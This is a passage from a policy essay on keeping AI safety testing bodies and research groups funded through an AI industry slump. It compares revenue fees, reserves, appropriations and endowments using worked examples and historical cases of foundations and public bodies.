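Criminals and careless businesses would gain from falling prices as much as anyone, and most of them don't pay for frontier research. The calculation covers only the cost of running models. Training a new frontier model would still be expensive, so less investment would probably delay the most advanced abilities.

Companies would also be under pressure to earn money from whatever they had. A developer that has to impress lenders next month may release a model with a promise to fix problems later, even if it would have tested the model for another month with two years of cash in the bank. It might also accept customers it would once have refused. If it turned to military work, as Chatham House expects, secrecy would make that work harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic already lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business, according to Nolan. A company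 short of money may drop limits on how its model may be used because it can't afford to lose a military customer.

### How the need for oversight compares with the money

Suppose a safety institute spends 60% of its effort testing new models and 40% checking models already in use. In a funding stall, companies might release half as many new models, which would cut the institute's work by 30%. If the institute lost half its money, it could do only about 70% of the remaining work. If cheaper AI also increased the work on existing models by half, its total workload would be only 10% below the original level, and the institute could do little more than half of it.

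The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why safety funding would probably fall faster in a stall than the need for oversight, which might even rise. AI companies' safety budgets would shrink and donors' shares would lose value while models kept improving. Bodies whose budgets a government had protected in advance would be exceptions, and the gap between need and funding would be smaller if most of the danger came from the few largest models.

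In a technical stall, the need for safety work would probably fall faster than its funding at first, because testers could catch up while governments were still spending budgets set during the boom. After two or three disappointing years, legislators and executives might cut funding much further than the danger justified, since monitoring the old models for misuse would take almost as much work as before.

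If the boom stalled because governments lost interest in AI, public money for safety work would probably fall faster than the need for it. Private companies could keep building with their own cash, while a testing centre inside a commerce ministry could lose its budget in a single year. If governments instead withdrew support because voters were afraid of AI, legislators might both slow construction and pay for more inspectors, so safety funding could grow while the need for it shrank.

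## How to fund safety work so that it survives a downturn

If safety funding is likely to fall faster than the need for it, governments and donors have to protect it before a slump begins. The money can come from a fee on AI companies, annual government budgets or an endowment. Each of these can fall short, but at different times and by different amounts.

### Five years of boom and slump

Suppose a testing body needs $84 million a year, the Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully equipped American centre. The AI industry's revenue runs 100, 140, 70, 60 and 80 over five years, with the first year set at 100. The example ignores inflation and makes these assumptions:

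- **Plain fee:** Companies pay a fixed share of revenue, which raises $84 million when revenue is 100. The body can't save a surplus.
- **Averaged fee:** Companies pay the same share of their average revenue over three years, and revenue was also 100 in the two years before the example starts. Anything above $84 million goes into a reserve, which starts empty and earns no interest.
- **Appropriation:** A legislature votes $84 million a year, cuts it by 25% in year four and leaves it there. The cut comes a year after the crash because officials draft budgets so far ahead.
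- **Endowment:** A fund worth $2.1 billion pays out 4% of its average value over three years. It holds no AI shares, but other shares fall too, so from year four it is worth 20% less. Otherwise its returns just cover its payments.

The 20% loss has a precedent in 2008–09, when the endowments of American research universities returned an average of −19.7% (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010, *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*).

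The table shows the body's income in millions of dollars.

| Year | Industry revenue | Plain fee | Averaged fee | Averaged fee with reserve | Appropriation | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 140 | 117.6 | 95.2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 58.8 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 60 | 50.4 | 75.6 | 84.0 | 63.0 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 80 | 67.2 | 58.8 | 64.4 | 63.0 | 72.8 |
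| Total shortfall | | 75.6 | 33.6 | 19.6 | 42.0 | 16.8 |

The plain fee does worst. A body that spent everything it received in year two would have to cut spending by 57% over the next two years.

The averaged fee mostly delays the shortfall. The reserve runs out in year five, when the industry is already recovering. If revenue returned to 100 in year six and stayed there, the average would remain low for two more years, and the body would end up $42 million short in total. A plain fee would leave it short by the same amount if it could save its surplus from year two. Under either fee, an opening reserve of $42 million, or six months' spending, would cover the slump.

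The reserve therefore matters more than the averaging. A plain fee set 11% higher, with a reserve, would pay for $84 million of work in all five years. But nobody knows in year one what revenue will average.

Averaging would also make companies pay 50% more per dollar of revenue in year four than in year one, just when they were short of cash. They would pay 67% more under a fee that divides a fixed budget among them, which is how regulators of shrinking industries have set fees. Averaging works badly in a fast-growing industry too. If revenue had been 50 and 70 in the two years before the example, the averaged fee would raise only $61.6 million in year one.

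A safety body with spare money in a boom could spend it on new tests instead of saving it. The Institute for Progress expects tests to last many years without major updates, so a centre could employ more engineers at first and fewer later. Spending on tests would work well in a technical stall, but in a funding stall models would keep improving and the tests would soon be too easy, so a reserve would be safer.

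The shortfall under the appropriation depends almost entirely on the size of the cut. With a 10% cut, it would be $16.8 million, the same as for the endowment. If the legislature closed the body in year four, the shortfall would be $168 million.

### What $2.1 billion buys

An endowment that pays out 4% a year has to be 25 times as large as the budget it supports:

$84 million ÷ 0.04 = $2.1 billion

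At a 5% spending rate, it would need only $1.68 billion. American university endowments spent close to that rate in fiscal 2025, averaging 4.9%, according to NACUBO-Commonfund. A 4% rate is more cautious because it leaves more of the return to keep up with inflation.

The money is easier to find in a boom. Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% charge on the $3 trillion the five largest companies have committed would raise about 70% of it. At the November sale price, less than 2% of the shares Anthropic's founders have pledged would cover all of it, but the trustees would have to sell those shares.

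If the endowment held only AI shares, and their value followed the industry's revenue, it would be worth $2.1 billion, $2.94 billion, $1.47 billion, $1.26 billion and $1.68 billion in the five years. Four per cent of those amounts is $84 million, $117.6 million, $58.8 million, $50.4 million and $67.2 million, the same as the plain fee raises. The government would have committed $2.1 billion to get an income that the fee would have raised without it.

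The David and Lucile Packard Foundation made this mistake with computer shares. Nearly all its money was in Hewlett-Packard, the company David Packard co-founded, because he had encouraged the trustees to keep the stock. Its assets fell from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). The foundation laid off 60 of its 160 staff. The trustees didn't decide to halve their holdings until summer 2002, after most of the losses had occurred.

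The Gates Foundation held bonds and no Microsoft shares, and its finances stayed healthy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nonprofits Yet Another Victim of Dow Rout as Grants Drop Off*.

Avoiding AI shares takes some effort now, because ordinary index funds hold a lot of them. Hiring skilled managers may not help. *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds* (Lo, Matveyev and Zeume, 2025) studied the tax filings of 374,351 American nonprofits and found that most endowments did worse than a passive benchmark. A low-fee index fund that excludes AI companies and their main suppliers would probably suit a safety endowment best.

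Mission hedging would mean doing the opposite. Roth Tran (2019) introduced the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* with foundations in mind. It could suit a donor who can give more in some years than in others, but it suits a testing body less well because it has to meet a payroll every month.

Trustees can also be too cautious. In 1998 the British government gave NESTA, a public body that supported inventors and artists, £200 million from the National Lottery, expecting it to earn £10 million to £12 million a year. The rules required NESTA to preserve its capital, and on legal advice it bought only government bills that matured in six months or less. Interest rates fell, and by 2002 its income was down to £8 million. NESTA had to ask for more money and got another £95 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts*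 (2004).

Short-term bills are especially risky for a body that has to survive a crash, because central banks usually cut interest rates during crashes. If rates fell to 1%, a $2.1 billion endowment in these bills would earn $21 million a year, less than the body would receive in any year shown in the table. NESTA later spread its money over bonds with terms of one to five years, which slows the fall in income but doesn't prevent it.

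### Rules for spending an endowment

Most endowments use one of three spending rules. Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026), a survey of 270 institutions, mostly universities, found that 75% use the rule in the example: they spend a percentage of the fund's value, usually averaged over about three years.

Another 7% of institutions increase the previous year's spending by inflation or a fixed percentage. In the example, this rule would still pay out $84 million after the crash, or 5% of the smaller fund. The fund could sustain that for a few years but would steadily drain if prices stayed low. Most institutions with this rule therefore keep spending within limits, such as 4% to 6% of the fund's average value.

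The remaining common type, used by 15%, is a hybrid. The most popular version takes 70% of its answer from last year's spending and 30% from the fund's current value. In year five of the example it would pay:

0.7 × $79.0 million + 0.3 × 4% × $1.68 billion ≈ $75.4 million

That is $2.6 million more than under the simple average. Endowments pay for a median of 29% of the budget at institutions that use hybrids, compared with 11% at institutions that spend a share of the fund's value. A testing body funded entirely by an endowment would have even more reason to choose a hybrid.

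### What endowments did in 2001, 2008 and 2022

American foundations as a whole came through the dot-com crash far better than Packard did. *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (Lawrence and Mukai, 2010) shows that foundations' assets fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2002, while their giving fell by less than 1% between 2001 and 2003.

The 2008 crisis was harder on foundations, whose assets fell by 17.2% that year and whose giving fell by 8.4% the next. Giving fell only about half as much as assets because nearly two in five of the foundations surveyed drew on their endowments to support their grants, and many based their budgets on their average assets over several years.

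Universities were less generous. Brown and colleagues found that when an endowment lost 10%, the university cut its payout by about 8% in the same year, although its own rule usually called for little immediate change. Gains had no comparable effect. The cuts came from universities whose endowments were close to their value when the current president took office, possibly because presidents did not want to leave a smaller fund than they inherited. When a university's endowment lost an amount equal to 10% of the university's budget, the university cut permanent academic posts by 2.9% that year and another 6.1% the next. Secretaries and maintenance workers also lost jobs, but the number of administrators did not change.

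An endowment for AI testing should have a minimum payout written into its founding deed. If the trustees adopt a spending rule only as a policy, they can abandon it during a downturn.

In 2022, averaging steadied spending as intended. The institutions that Cambridge Associates has followed since 2016 spent 3.9% of their opening value in fiscal 2022, down from 4.9% the year before. Their dollar spending probably didn't fall, since investments had soared in 2021 and averaging kept spending from rising as fast. The rate rose to 4.6% in 2023, after markets had fallen.

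Norway's government aims to spend no more than its oil fund's expected real return, about 3% of the fund a year. The government's *National Budget 2023*, written while markets were falling, planned to spend 2.5%, partly so that a further loss would not force sudden cuts. On a fund of 12.5 trillion kroner, the difference of half a percentage point came to about 62 billion kroner.

### Budgets for several years and powers that last

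A legislature that won't fund an endowment can still approve several years of money at once. If it had voted in year two, during the boom, to provide $84 million a year for years three to five, the body in the example could have planned its hiring through the whole slump. It would also have avoided the American testing centre's current problem of being unable to recruit under stopgap budgets.

Advance funding protects a body from delay and neglect, but a majority that wants to close it can still take the money back. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance to shield its plans from yearly politics. In July 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for 2026 and 2027, and the corporation announced that it would close, according to Roll Call's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting will shut down this fall* (2025).

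A legal duty to test models makes it harder to cut safety work quietly. If a statute required a government safety body to test every model above a certain ability and publish how many it had tested, a minister who left the body's posts empty would soon cause a visible breach of the law. The duty could become outdated, leaving the body to spend its reduced budget on tests that no longer matter. To prevent this, the statute could set the duty and let ministers update the list of tests by regulation.

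A legal right to test models would be most useful in a slump, when companies might lack both the staff and the inclination to help. It should cover models that companies use only internally, and it should bind whoever buys a bankrupt developer's models. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks and about officials using the power to punish a firm they disliked. Strict security and a right of appeal to a court would ease much of this worry, though they would cause some delay. The right would cost much less than an endowment, but it is useless without people to do the testing.

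Those people need to be able to move between institutions. The Institute for Progress mentions assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits work temporarily in a federal agency, and loans of staff from other agencies. It regards both as stopgaps, too small to run even a limited centre. In a slump, such arrangements could still keep a team of testers employed. A university might take in researchers the government could no longer pay, or the centre might borrow specialists from another agency. For this to work quickly, governments would have to let security clearances and pension rights move with the person.

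Making it easy for testers to move to AI companies would also mean that more of them examine a company they hope to join, so conflict-of-interest rules would have to be stricter.

### The costs of too much protection

A body with a more secure income is harder to close when it stops being useful. That could happen if companies learned to test their own models reliably, or if the main danger moved from large developers to something the body knows little about. Its managers would then have strong reasons to find new work for it. The National Audit Office advised departments to decide, before creating a permanent endowment, what change of circumstances would justify ending the activity.

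The fund does not have to be permanent. If it earned 4% a year after inflation and could spend its capital, it would need $934 million to pay out $84 million a year for 15 years, less than half the $2.1 billion a permanent fund would need. The legislature would then have to decide whether to renew the body. A poor decade for investments would exhaust the money early, so the fund would have to invest more cautiously than a permanent one.

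NESTA's case suggests that an endowment can outlast the organisation it was meant for. In 2012 the British government abolished NESTA as a public body and turned it into a charity, but put the endowment, by then worth £321 million, into a trust. According to the UK Government's *NESTA* (2012), the government had considered whether NESTA did technical work, needed political impartiality or had to establish facts independently, and decided that it met none of these criteria. An AI testing institute meets all three, so it would have a stronger case for staying public.

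The other objection is that a body with its own money may answer to no one. A director with $84 million a year could pursue a pet theory or keep a weak team, and no committee could threaten to cut the budget. At NESTA's trust, a minister appoints a Protector to check that the charity uses the money properly. In Norway, only parliament can approve transfers from the oil fund, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*.

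A yearly vote like Norway's would bring back most of the political risk that an endowment is supposed to remove. For a testing body, the legislature could instead appoint the trustees for staggered terms, receive an audit every year and review the body's purpose every five years. It could then remove bad managers but could not cut the body's funding after one unwelcome report. But trustees can also become too friendly with the director, or with AI companies, and a legislature with no budget to vote on may stop paying attention.

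A large reserve raises a smaller version of the same problem. Companies will say that a regulator with six months' spending in the bank is overcharging them, and a finance minister may want to take the money. A published ceiling on the reserve, with a rebate once it is reached, would address the companies' complaint. Only a law restricting the money to testing would do much to restrain the minister, and the legislature could repeal it.

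On cost alone, a fee with a large reserve looks best for a government. In the example, it needs $42 million in advance, compared with $2.1 billion for the endowment. The evaluation clearinghouse could also use a fee with a large reserve. An endowment makes more sense when a donor provides the money, because taxpayers then don't have to fund 25 years of budgets at once.

### Independent research groups

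A charity with twenty researchers can't levy a fee, and few donors will endow it. It can still estimate how badly a crash would hurt:

Share of income lost = share of income from AI-linked donors × fall in those donors' giving

The Pacific Marine Conservation Council, which worked on sustainable fishing, lost 35% of its budget when the Packard Foundation ended its grant, according to the Los Angeles Times.

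How much a safety group loses in a downturn depends heavily on how far its donors cut their giving. Packard cut its total grants by 59%, from $615 million in 2000 to $250 million in 2002. A safety group that spends $4 million a year and gets 60% of it from donors who cut that deeply would lose about 36% of its income, or $1.4 million a year. If its donors cut by 8.4%, as American foundations did in 2009, it would lose 5%, or about $200,000.

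Groups can easily underestimate the AI-linked share of their funding. A grant from an intermediary fund counts if the fund's donors hold stock in AI companies. If 70% of the fund's money comes from Anthropic employees, 70% of the grant is AI-linked. Free computing from AI companies also counts, at the price the group would pay for it elsewhere.

The formula gives an average, but donors rarely cut every grant by the same percentage. Packard made 1,510 grants in 2001 and 874 in 2002. It protected causes its founders had cared about, such as a children's hospital and a marine research institute, but almost eliminated its grants for improving how charities were run. A group with one large AI-linked donor should therefore work out what would happen if it lost the whole grant.

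To find how long a reserve would last without any cuts, a group can divide its months of reserve by the share of income lost. The $4 million group, with six months' spending in the bank and 36% of its income gone, would have:

6 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 17 months

That may not be enough, because foundations generally base their giving on their finances over the previous one to three years, so grants can stay low well after share prices recover. To last three years, the group would need about 13 months of reserves. If only 30% of its income were AI-linked, it would need six and a half months.

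The other main protection is to hire only with money already received. With $1.2 million in the bank and researchers who cost $200,000 a year each, a group can employ six people for one year or two people for three. Hiring six would be reasonable if they knew their jobs might end after a year, but reckless if the group had promised them three years because a donor hoped to sell some shares in the spring. A group that receives donated AI shares should sell them straight away, for the same reason an endowment should.

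A signed grant is more reliable than a hoped-for one but less reliable than cash in hand. Packard honoured all its existing multi-year commitments during the crash, and in 2003 it planned to pay out 8.6% of its assets to do so and to soften other cuts. The FTX Future Fund could not honour its commitments. Before relying on a signed grant to hire staff, a group should ask what the donor's money is invested in.

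These rules slow a group down, and some researchers think the next two years matter more than the following ten. They see a year's spending held in the bank as a year of lost research. But a group only has to build its reserve once, and after that it can spend all its income. Donors could also pay for the reserve separately, so that the money doesn't come out of current projects. A group that still prefers to spend everything now may be right, but its staff should know how many months of salary are left.
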